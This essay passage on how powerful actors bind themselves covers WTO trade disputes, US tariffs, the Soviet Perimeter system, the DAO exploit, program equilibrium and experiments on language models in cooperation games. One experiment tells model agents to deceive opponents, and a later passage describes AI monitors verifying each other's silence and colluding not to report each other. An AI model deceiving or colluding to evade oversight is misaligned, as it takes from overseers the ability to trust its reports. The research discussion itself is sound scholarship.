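In *After Victory*, the political scientist Ikenberry (2000) asks why the United States accepted rules that bind it. He treats victory in a great war as a windfall of power. The winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or build an order that they will accept. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment, so the winner offers them a bargain. It accepts limits on how it uses its present advantage, and in return they commit to an order that suits it. Ikenberry calls this limiting the "returns to power". The losers know that they have not lost everything for good, as after an election in a democracy.

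The bargain makes most sense if the winner expects its lead to shrink. Suppose domination is worth 10 to it while it leads and 2 after others catch up, and rules are worth 7 and then 6. If it weighs the two periods equally, rules are better, 13 to 12. If its lead will never shrink, domination is better, 20 to 14, and it needs another reason to bind itself.

Ikenberry expects a larger lead to make such bargains more likely, because the winner can offer more and weaker states have more reason to fear it. In Anne Meng's African data, strong leaders shared little power, which suggests the opposite about rulers. Ikenberry also thinks democracies are better at binding themselves, partly because foreign governments can follow their debates and lobby the participants.

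Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to bind other countries while staying as free as it could. He also accepts that fear of the Soviet Union might have held the American alliance together anyway, so he relies heavily on the 1990s, when the alliance survived without that threat. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) limit a dominant state. Trade disputes are a good way to check because they come with dates, rulings and sums of money.

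### The steel tariffs of 2002

WTO members promise to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings and to treat one another equally. If one member complains about another, a panel rules on the complaint. The loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. Before the WTO opened in 1995, the losing country could veto a ruling, a power the United States pushed to end. The WTO cannot fine anyone, but it can authorise the winner to retaliate. According to the American Society of International Law's briefing *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*, the winner may raise duties on the loser's goods by an amount equal to the trade it has lost.

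In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel, intending to keep them for three years. The European Union and seven other WTO members complained, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States on 10 November 2003. The EU then threatened sanctions worth 2.2 billion dollars from mid-December, and Japan and South Korea were considering their own, according to PBS NewsHour's *President Bush Lifts Steel Tariffs to Avert Trade War* (2003). Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December. The WTO formally adopted the ruling six days later, according to the European Commission.

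The European threat amounted to roughly one five-thousandth of the American economy, which was then worth about 11.5 trillion dollars. But the EU had chosen its targets with the 2004 election in mind, and the sanctions would have mattered much more to some of the voters Bush needed. The targets included orange juice and farm equipment, according to DW's *Avoids Trade War with EU by Ending Steel Tariffs*. The Los Angeles Times' *Steel Tariffs Are Judged Illegal* adds Californian rice, fruit and nuts, and notes that Harley-Davidson of Wisconsin had sold 21,900 of its 263,700 motorcycles in Western Europe the year before. American steel buyers also threatened to punish Bush at the polls if he kept the tariffs, while steelmakers threatened to do so if he lifted them.

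Bush said the tariffs had done their job by giving steelmakers time to modernise. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that 31 steel companies, with a third of the country's capacity, were still trying to get out of bankruptcy, and concluded that he had really lifted the tariffs because of the European threat. The timing supports this, though the steel users probably mattered too. Wallach (2003) argued in *U.S. to Comply with WTO Order* that the WTO had just forced the president of the world's most powerful country to reverse his policy. Still, Bush had kept the tariffs for 20 months, and the United States incurred no penalty for them.

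### An appeals court without judges

WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean judge in 2016. The United States has blocked all new appointments since 2017, complaining that the judges went beyond what members had agreed, for example in a case about American cotton subsidies (RFD-TV, *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*). When two more judges' terms ended in December 2019, only one judge remained, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals. President Biden did not reverse the policy (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*). On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of judges for the hundredth time (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

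A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The WTO's legal director counts 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States has in effect recovered the veto it gave up in 1995, and so has every other member. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling against some of its tax credits to the Appellate Body, whose vacancies it had just refused to fill, according to Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

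Nobody could force the United States to back down on this as the EU had in 2003. Blocking an appointment broke no clear rule, because every member has the right to withhold consent. It also caused no particular exporter a measurable loss of trade, so other countries had no amount on which to base retaliatory tariffs. By 2026, 130 members were jointly proposing to fill the vacancies, but they had no penalty to impose.

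The United States had filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, according to the legal director's figures, so it gave up something it had used when it disabled the court. But it lost less than most members, because a country whose market everyone wants can often win through bargaining what a smaller country could win only in court.

American officials would say the judges broke the bargain first. The Office of the US Trade Representative maintains in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that members have still not addressed its "fundamental concerns". This complaint resembles Hobbes's warning that a judge set over the sovereign becomes the real sovereign. The US complaint would be more persuasive if the United States had accepted the reforms New Zealand's ambassador drafted in 2019, which met many of its objections.

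### Emergency tariffs and the Supreme Court

In April 2025 President Trump announced the highest American tariffs in nearly a century, with a minimum of 10 per cent on imports from almost everywhere. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. More than 20 trading partners responded by opening their markets or making deals, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). The EU prepared retaliation against 93 billion euros of American goods but suspended it after agreeing to a 15 per cent tariff cap. The alliance meant to reassure weaker states had also left them dependent on the United States, and one likely reason the EU held back is that it needed American weapons and support for Ukraine.

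American importers and states did better in the courts. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs. That day Trump ordered officials to stop collecting them. Mondaq's *Relief In Sight* (2026) reports that by early October the government had refunded about 126 billion dollars, including interest, out of roughly 166 billion it had collected unlawfully. In November it was still contesting refunds for importers who had not sued, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

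A domestic court therefore obtained obedience and repayment, which the WTO could not. But the court was enforcing Congress's power over taxation, not America's promises to other countries. If Congress had voted for the same tariffs, they would have been lawful at home even if they exceeded every WTO ceiling. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it barred private lawsuits based on them. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan defend domestic courts' general reluctance to enforce international agreements unless the parties clearly wanted them to. They argue that too much coercion can weaken the parties' own reasons to cooperate.

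Within hours of the ruling, Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. This section caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress agrees to more (Anadolu's *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* (2026)). In May the US Court of International Trade ruled these tariffs unlawful too, but an appeals court suspended the judgment and they ran until July (Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026)).

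The administration then used Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair foreign practices, to impose tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Importers and states have challenged these tariffs too. On 25 November USTR proposed higher tariffs on 14 economies, which it accused of producing more than the market would support. The table compares some of the main proposed rates with those the Supreme Court struck down, using figures from Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026).

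| Economy | Emergency tariff (%) | Proposed tariff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15 | 15 |
| Japan | 15 | 15 |
| China | 20 | 20 |
| India | 25 | 25 |
| Taiwan | 20 | 15 |
| Vietnam | 20 | 35 |

Of the 14 rates, six stay the same, six fall and two rise. Justice Kavanaugh had warned in his dissent that the ruling might do little to constrain a president, because other laws also allow tariffs.

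The ruling did make tariffs slower to impose. In April 2025 Trump raised the rate on many Chinese goods to 145 per cent in about a week. The excess-capacity investigations began in March 2026, and public hearings on the proposed tariffs will not start until late January 2027. A president who must first investigate and hold hearings cannot threaten a country with a prohibitive tariff that takes effect within days. Congress could restrict him further. Democrats won both houses in November, but they would need two thirds of each to override his veto.

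### Whether interest explains it all

*The Limits of International Law* (2005), by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, argues that states follow international law when it suits their interests, and that a rule's legal status gives them no further reason to comply. In their account, much apparent compliance is states doing what they would have done anyway. The rest comes from coordination, coercion, or two states each holding back because the other can retaliate. On this view, the steel case was a bargain between the United States and Europe, and the WTO mainly determined who had broken it. The United States stopped cooperating when it later came to care more about tariffs than about the bargain.

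Defenders of the trade rules reply that leaving them has costs that build up too slowly to deter a government at the start. Suppose breaking the rules gains a country 10 a year but costs it 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on, as other countries make other arrangements. After four years it has gained 40 and lost 10. The yearly cost exceeds the yearly gain only after year ten, and the country is worse off overall only after year nineteen, so a president who serves four or eight years will see the policy as a success.

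Some of these consequences are already visible. In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up their own appeals arrangement without the United States. When the tariff of February 2026 pushed American rates above those promised to the EU, the EU suspended work on implementing its side of the deal, according to Mondaq's *Return Of The Tariffs*. The next month a ban on customs duties for digital products lapsed because WTO members could not agree to extend it. The United States had wanted to make the ban permanent, but other countries can withhold consent too. Those that did cited lost revenue, so they were probably not taking revenge. None of this has yet changed American policy.

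Goldsmith and Posner can accept all this, because harm that comes much later still affects a state's interest. It is harder to predict from their theory what a government will count as its interest. In 2003, when it gave way over steel, the United States produced about 29 per cent of the world's output and China about 4. By 2024 the shares were about 26 and 17, so the United States had not outgrown everyone who could punish it. It abandoned the rules because its governments had come to want different things, which is the type shift problem.

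### How much others could still do

The United States was far from immune to retaliation in 2025. Few countries could hurt it alone, but investors could. A week after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, they were selling American government bonds, and he paused most of the higher rates for 90 days. Like Charles II, he needed lenders, though his would still lend at higher interest rates. Brazil has taken its complaint about American tariffs to the WTO. The United States blocked its first request for a panel on 24 November 2026 and cannot block a second, according to Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026). But if Brazil wins, the United States can stall the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

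China had the strongest means of retaliation. In 2025 it answered Trump's tariffs with tariffs of up to 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers could not quickly buy elsewhere. The two governments then agreed a series of truces. In its November 2026 proposals, USTR wrote that the tariff on China should be closer to 40 per cent, but it proposed 20 because the two sides were still negotiating over Chinese commitments on rare earths and farm purchases. It proposed up to 35 per cent for Vietnam, falling to 20 if Vietnam makes a deal.

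## Machines built to act without an enforcer: the Soviet Dead Hand and the DAO

If nobody is strong enough to hold an actor to its word, the actor might build a machine to do it. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme version, which he called a doomsday machine. It could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, and nobody could stop it. An enemy who knew this would have nothing to gain by attacking, even if he was sure that no president would choose to retaliate.

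Kahn did not recommend building one. He thought it would be frightening, persuasive and perhaps cheap, which are good qualities in a deterrent. But nobody could control it, and if deterrence failed once, it would kill everyone.

Schelling preferred threats that create a risk of disaster without making it certain. In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who accelerates to full speed and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't have to convince the hitchhiker that he would crash on purpose, because at that speed they may crash anyway. Schelling thought that American troops in Europe deterred the Soviet Union in a similar way, since even a small war there might grow into a nuclear one that neither side had chosen.

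A threat must carry a risk of war large enough to frighten the other side and small enough for the threatener to bear. Suppose a country gains 1 by seizing an island and loses 9 if war follows. It will hold back if it thinks the chance of war is above 10 per cent. The defender gains 1 if the threat works and loses 9 if there is a war. Schelling considers the case where the risk of accidental war after the other side has complied rises in proportion to the chance that the threat would be carried out. If the accidental risk is half the threatened one, a 12 per cent threat carries a 6 per cent risk of accident and is worth 0.4 to the defender on average. Above 20 per cent, the defender expects to lose more than it gains, and a threat of certain war would be worth −4.

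This kind of threat doesn't require a court or resolve, because the threatened harm may happen by chance. But the driver can lift his foot at any time, so the risk binds him only while he keeps creating it.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built something closer to Kahn's machine. Its technical name was Perimeter, though some called it Dead Hand (Thompson, 2009, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*). Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation.

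The American nuclear analyst Blair (1993) made the system public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* after interviewing people who had designed and operated it. He described how it worked in a test on 13 November 1984. The general staff, the highest military command, activated a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station's sensors could then detect nearby nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the general staff. In a real attack, the station would respond by sending a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire, and the missiles would launch without help from their local crews. In the test, a missile in Kazakhstan launched on the signal from one such rocket and flew to Kamchatka.

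Blair wrote that everything was automatic except some mechanical steps that a small team had to carry out. Later accounts say the team could decide whether to launch. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* describes three conditions for a launch. The leadership had to give permission in advance, instruments had to detect nuclear strikes on the ground, and all communications had to be lost. The duty officers in a deep bunker could then launch the command rockets.

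According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the lines to the general staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system treated the leaders as alive and shut itself down. If the lines were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The last step therefore depended on a few officers, or perhaps only one. Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, what he would do if he were alone in the bunker. Yarynich said he could not tell whether he would push the button. An American planner who knew this would have faced only a probability of retaliation, as in Schelling's theory, but even a modest probability of losing most American cities would have been a strong deterrent.

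### Why it did not bind its owners

The Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, however, so American planners could not take it into account. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test and saw nothing unusual in it. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", since such a system deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Yarynich cautiously shared some of the details with Blair in the early 1990s.

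Some Soviet accounts offer another explanation, that Perimeter was partly for the benefit of the country's own leaders. If radar reported incoming missiles, a leader who feared losing his own missiles might fire them within minutes, even if the report was wrong. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The system could serve this purpose even if it was kept secret. If the accounts are right, Perimeter removed one reason for Soviet leaders to fire early, but it could not stop them from firing.

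The owners also kept control of the machine, since they could leave it off or dismantle it, and it was dangerous only after the general staff had activated it. Blair thought that a president could not dismantle it alone, because the armed forces would have a say. If so, the obstacle was the people around the president, as it is for a ruler whose captains can refuse him.

It is not surprising that the best-known doomsday machine, Perimeter, was built to punish an enemy, because an owner has much more reason and opportunity to disable a machine that enforces his own promise. A Soviet leader had every reason to keep Perimeter in working order while he was alive, because it protected him. He might have thought retaliation pointless once his country was in ruins, but he would probably have been dead by then, so the machine would have gone against his wishes only briefly, if at all. A machine that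 enforces its owner's promise stops him from doing what he wants every day that it works, and he is alive, has engineers and may have years to find a way around it.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization, was meant to restrain the people who used it. A group of programmers launched it in April 2016 as an investment fund without managers. It ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep identical copies of a ledger and run the programs stored on it. Even the author of such a program cannot edit it once it is stored, unless its code allows edits. Investors bought voting tokens with Ethereum's currency, ether, and were to vote on which projects the program would fund. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description of it.

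By the end of May, investors had put in about 12 million ether, worth roughly 150 million dollars, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2017 report on the fund. This was about a seventh of all the ether in existence.

Investors who disagreed with the fund's choices could leave and take their share. When they did, the code sent their ether before reducing their recorded balance. On 17 June someone exploited this with a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as the ether arrived. Because the balance had not yet changed, the code paid again. An investor with 100 ether who made the request thirty times would leave with 3,000. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth around 50 million dollars, before the drain stopped. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was not theft, because the code had allowed every payment.

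The code also prevented anyone who left the fund from spending the ether for 27 days, which gave the network time to respond. Ethereum's developers first proposed that its computers refuse all transactions from the fund, but dropped this plan after learning that attackers could use the new rule to clog the network. They then proposed changing the ledger to move all the fund's ether, including what the attacker had taken, to an account from which investors could reclaim it at 1 ether per 100 tokens.

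The developers could not impose this change, because each operator chose which software to run. In an online poll weighted by holdings, 87 per cent were in favour, though holders of only about 5 per cent of all ether took part. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July, and the investors could recover their money. Programmers call such a split in the rules a fork.

A minority thought a ledger was worthless if people could rewrite it, even for a good cause, so they kept the old one running as Ethereum Classic. The attacker still had the 3.6 million coins on that ledger, but they soon traded for a fraction of ether's price.

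The code bound the attacker, the investors and the programmers, none of whom could change a payment alone, but it did not bind the operators acting together. The operators were the fund's outside enforcers, much as the soldiers in Seoul were for Yoon's decree, and the code stayed in force only while most operators chose to run it.

Operators do not always agree to a rescue. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a piece of shared code, which froze about 514,000 ether in other people's accounts, then worth roughly 150 million dollars, as much as the whole DAO had raised. The owners asked for a similar change to the ledger, but the network never adopted it. One likely reason is that the frozen sum was only about half a per cent of all ether, so most operators had nothing to recover. A result produced by code can therefore stand even when the people it hurts strongly want it reversed,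 provided that enough others are indifferent or opposed.

An actor could bind itself this way only if it could not take over the network or pressure its operators, which is the power shift problem again. At the time, anyone with more than half of the network's computing power could block payments or reverse recent ones. Attackers did this in 2019 and 2020 on Ethereum Classic, whose supporters had split off to keep the ledger from being rewritten.

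### Programs that read each other's code

A more ambitious idea is to let two programs bind their owners to each other. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players, instead of choosing actions, submit programs that can read each other's source code before acting. The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma is "cooperate if your code equals mine, otherwise defect". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that three authors had described it before Tennenholtz, the first in 1984.

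Suppose two players play once, with the same payoffs as in the oil contracts. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows what you get with each program.

| Your program | Other uses same-code rule | Other always defects | Other always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-code rule | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 5 |
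| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the other player has submitted the same-code rule, your best reply is to submit it too, because their program defects if the codes differ. Both players then get 3 without a court or a second round. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. He proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so to reach the better one, the players still have to expect it.

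Unlike in the oil contracts, cooperation here doesn't depend on patience. An actor that could get 2.8 on its own and cares nothing about the future still prefers the 3 from cooperating, because it never gets the chance to cheat and collect 5. But an actor that can get 3 or more on its own, such as one that has entirely outgrown the others, has no reason to submit a cooperative program, however good the technology is.

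The same-code rule is also fragile. Two programs with the same behaviour would defect against each other if one were in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A more robust program cooperates only if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such programs cooperate if they can search for long enough, because a theorem in logic about statements that refer to their own provability shows that a proof exists. This holds even though each program seems to need the other's cooperation proved first.

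*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that proofs may be infeasible if the other program is a large neural network. An alternative is to simulate it. The simplest program that does this cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. The 5 per cent chance ends the chain of simulations after about twenty steps on average, and both programs cooperate. However, the program also cooperates with a habitual defector 5 per cent of the time.

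All of these programs assume that the code each player shows is the code that will run. If you could show the same-code rule and then run "always defect", you would get 5 and the other player 0. The other player would foresee this and defect, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma would return. Somebody therefore has to run both programs faithfully on a computer that neither player controls. Proposals for AI systems that enforce treaties, or for computer chips that lock themselves, need the same guarantee. The strongest actor still faces the original difficulty, because the computer is safe only if someone can stop that actor from interfering with it.

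### What language models do in such games

Until recently, people had to write these programs by hand, which they found hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in an open tournament in 2013, each program received its opponent's source code, but the top three programs didn't use it and played at random. Language models can now read and write such code, so researchers have begun to test them.

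In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked models to read the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled nearly every name in the code.

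They then had agents based on Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. Each program received the other's code and played ten rounds. The agents then studied the results and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive if it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where better-scoring types spread, both honest and deceptive agents could take over the population in the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their score replaced both.

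These agents could replace their programs after every match, so this did not test Tennenholtz's one-shot case. Their programs also used the opponent's code most in the first match and later relied more on what had happened in earlier matches. Repetition probably sustained much of the cooperation, as it did among Dal Bó and Fréchette's human subjects.

Glass replaced the code with short written strategies. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all, while the recipient can do nothing. A language model read both players' strategies and applied the dictator's. In a tournament of nine strategies, each played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The best strategy shared with exactly those that would share in return. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took everything came last because only the one that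 always shared gave it anything.

Glass's result is less encouraging than his opening example of a powerful civilisation that can read a weaker one's intentions suggests, because all his players are sometimes recipients. With his payoffs, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so it benefits from giving shares if that brings it some in return. A player that was always the dictator would receive nothing in return for sharing, so it would do best by taking everything. The model also applies each document faithfully, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another.

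A third experiment tested a looser form of the same-code rule. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models defected every time at 0 and cooperated every time at 100. In their explanations, they often treated similarity as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a similarity of 80 per cent, but never at 100.

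This kind of cooperation needs no promise, since each model reasons only about what its near-copy will do. It is also easy to abuse, because some of the models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. A stronger party that controlled the scores could probably get others to cooperate without cooperating itself.

In most of these experiments, the researchers or their software enforced the rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models in four games. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates.

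| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single game, no support | 7 |
| New partners who can see past conduct | 23–32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70 |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80 |

In the two most effective arrangements, the experimenters' software carried out the models' agreements, so the models could not back out. The gap narrowed when the researchers simulated a population that shifts towards better-scoring models. Repeated games then also came close to full cooperation, without any binding agreement.

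### What such devices need

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä classifies the ways future AI systems might make commitments to one another. She asks whether each method can express a wide range of promises, works for many kinds of system, and has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. She finds that none clearly meets all three criteria. Perimeter, the DAO and the programs fall into two of her categories.

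| Device | Leskelä's category | What it can express | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Automatic mechanism | One threat | Its owners |
| The DAO | Automatic mechanism | Rules for payments | Most of the network's operators |
| Same-code programs | Mutual transparency | Any move in the game | Whoever controls the computer |

Automatic mechanisms are easy to verify when they are simple, but simple ones cannot carry out complicated agreements. Leskelä thinks such mechanisms suit destructive threats best. Most other ways of making a commitment believable take some effort from both sides, and people will make that effort for a trade they want but not for a threat against themselves.

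Mutual transparency can support far more kinds of commitment, but it suits compact programs better than large neural networks, which may be as opaque to one another as human brains. Leskelä adds that even a fully readable agent could cheat later by using something it set up in its surroundings before the inspection.

She also considers an arbitrator, a system that several parties build together to check whether each means what it promises. It would have to remain much more capable than every party it judged. A party that accepted such an arbitrator would no longer be the strongest actor in the relevant sense. Hobbes made the same objection to setting a judge over the sovereign. Networks of trust might take fewer resources. If A can check B's promises and B can check C's, then A and C can deal through B. This works only as long as B can still understand C, so a party that improves much faster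 than its neighbours drops out of the network.

Transparency between machines can also hurt people outside the agreement. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, programs cooperated more when they had more information about one another, which the researchers consider a danger. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to check or report on another, and two systems that could verify each other's silence might agree not to report each other.

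### When the machine is wrong

A device that nobody can stop will also carry out mistakes. Leskelä notes that odd weather has helped bring nuclear forces close to a mistaken launch. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. That error alone would not have triggered Perimeter, which required explosions on the ground and silence from the general staff. Still, Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch. If a device has a 1 per cent chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance over thirty years is about 26 per cent.

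The DAO's code contained a different kind of mistake. It ran exactly as written, but its programmers had put two steps in the wrong order. Testing can find some errors of this kind, but if an agreement is meant to last for decades, situations will also arise that nobody thought to test.

Letting someone correct the device also lets them release its owner from the promise. If the owner holds that power, it is no more bound by the device than Hobbes's sovereign is by its own laws. If others hold the power, they must be able to refuse the owner, which means they may refuse a correction they should make. Ethereum's operators rescued the DAO's investors in 2016, but they did not rescue the people whose ether was frozen by accident the following year.

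## George Washington's resignation and the idea of resolute choice

If no outsider or machine can hold the strongest actor to its word, its promise depends on its character alone. George Washington is the usual example of someone who gave up power although nobody could make him. On 23 December 1783, more than two years after the British surrender at Yorktown, he resigned as commander-in-chief of the Continental Army before Congress in Annapolis, Maryland. He said in his *Resignation Address* that he was leaving "the great theatre of Action", and he handed back his commission.

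By resigning, Washington kept a promise of sorts. When he took command in 1775, he told New York's provincial congress that he and his officers would be glad to return to private life once American liberty was secure. Congress's reply to his resignation, in the American Revolution Institute's *United States Congress to George Washington* (2021), praised him for "invariably regarding the rights of the civil power". McDonald relates in *Cincinnatus Reborn* that the spectators wept and that, according to the painter Benjamin West, George III thought giving up power made Washington "the greatest character of the age".

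### How free Washington was to stay

Washington had some of what he would have needed to seize power. Milestone Documents' *George Washington* describes him as the new states' only leader and symbol of unity during the war. Congress could not levy taxes and owed its soldiers a great deal of back pay. In March 1783 an anonymous letter circulated among officers camped at Newburgh, New York, urging them to defy Congress if it did not meet their demands. Washington talked them out of it. In June unpaid soldiers surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting, and Congress left the city.

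By December Washington had much less power. He had sent most of the army home during the summer, and the British had left New York in November. The thirteen states had their own governments and militias, and men who wanted their pay would not necessarily have fought their neighbours to make him king. So by resigning he gave up little power that he could still have used. Newburgh is the better test, because he then had an angry army and refused to turn it on Congress.

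Even Washington's conduct at Newburgh doesn't show that he resisted a temptation to take power. He wanted to go home to his estate and cared a great deal about his reputation, so he may never have wished to rule. Resolute choice means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even though breaking it would now be more advantageous. If Washington didn't want power, he needed no such resolve to give it up.

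His departure from the presidency is even weaker evidence. Electors chose him unanimously in 1789 and 1792, and he could probably have won a third term, but he left voluntarily after two, as Hillman notes in *Resignation of Military Commission*. However, he had never promised to stop at two, and in 1788 he had written to the Marquis de Lafayette that he saw no reason to bar the country from re-electing a man it needed.

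### From custom to law

Thomas Jefferson did more than Washington to turn two terms into a rule. When he declined to run again in 1807, he argued that without a limit set by the Constitution or by practice, the presidency would become an office for life. The custom held for more than a century, though not every president kept to it willingly. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, but his party chose someone else on the thirty-sixth ballot. Theodore Roosevelt, who had served nearly two terms, ran again in 1912 and lost.

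So parties and voters helped enforce the two-term tradition, but in 1940 they declined to. Germany had just conquered France, and Franklin Roosevelt won a third term with 449 of 531 electoral votes. He won a fourth in 1944 and died the following April. No court could have stopped him, because he had broken no law. In 1947 a Republican Congress proposed an amendment barring anyone from being elected president more than twice, and enough states had ratified it by February 1951. Courts and election officials can now keep a third-term candidate off the ballot, although presidents in other countries have often found ways around such laws.

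### The toxin puzzle

Philosophers usually use a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983 to ask whether someone who is really tempted to abandon a plan can keep to it just because he made it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention. If it finds that you have it, the money will reach your account tomorrow morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink the toxin that afternoon.

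Suppose you would pay 10,000 dollars to avoid the illness. The table shows how you end up in each case.

| At midnight | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| You don't intend to drink | −10,000 | 0 |

In both rows you do 10,000 better by not drinking. Levy (2009) reconstructs the argument in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*: you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Kavka held that people can't intend to do what they believe they will have no reason to do. So you can't form the intention to drink, and you can't win the money.

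Schelling's house buyer would solve this with a bet. You could sign a contract that gives your most prized possessions to your worst enemy if you don't drink. But Mele (2021), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, points out that Kavka's billionaire forbids such external incentives. Like the strongest actor, you then have nobody to penalise you. The puzzle also closely resembles the loan without a court, except that this lender can read the borrower's mind. He pays first, but only if she intends to keep her side of the deal.

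### Why a rational person might drink

Most philosophers agree with Kavka that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters.

McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), compares several ways of planning. A myopic planner adopts whatever plan looks best now, without noticing that he will later abandon it. A sophisticated planner foresees this and adopts only plans that he will still want to carry out, which is why Ulysses has to be tied to the mast. A resolute planner adopts the best plan available and then carries it out because he adopted it. In the toxin case, the sophisticated planner gets nothing and the resolute one gets 990,000. In the loan game, if the lender can tell the two apart, a resolute borrower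 gets the loan, repays it and gains 30, while a sophisticated one gets no loan. McClennen thinks it odd to call a way of choosing rational if it predictably leaves you poorer or requires restraints that a resolute person could do without.

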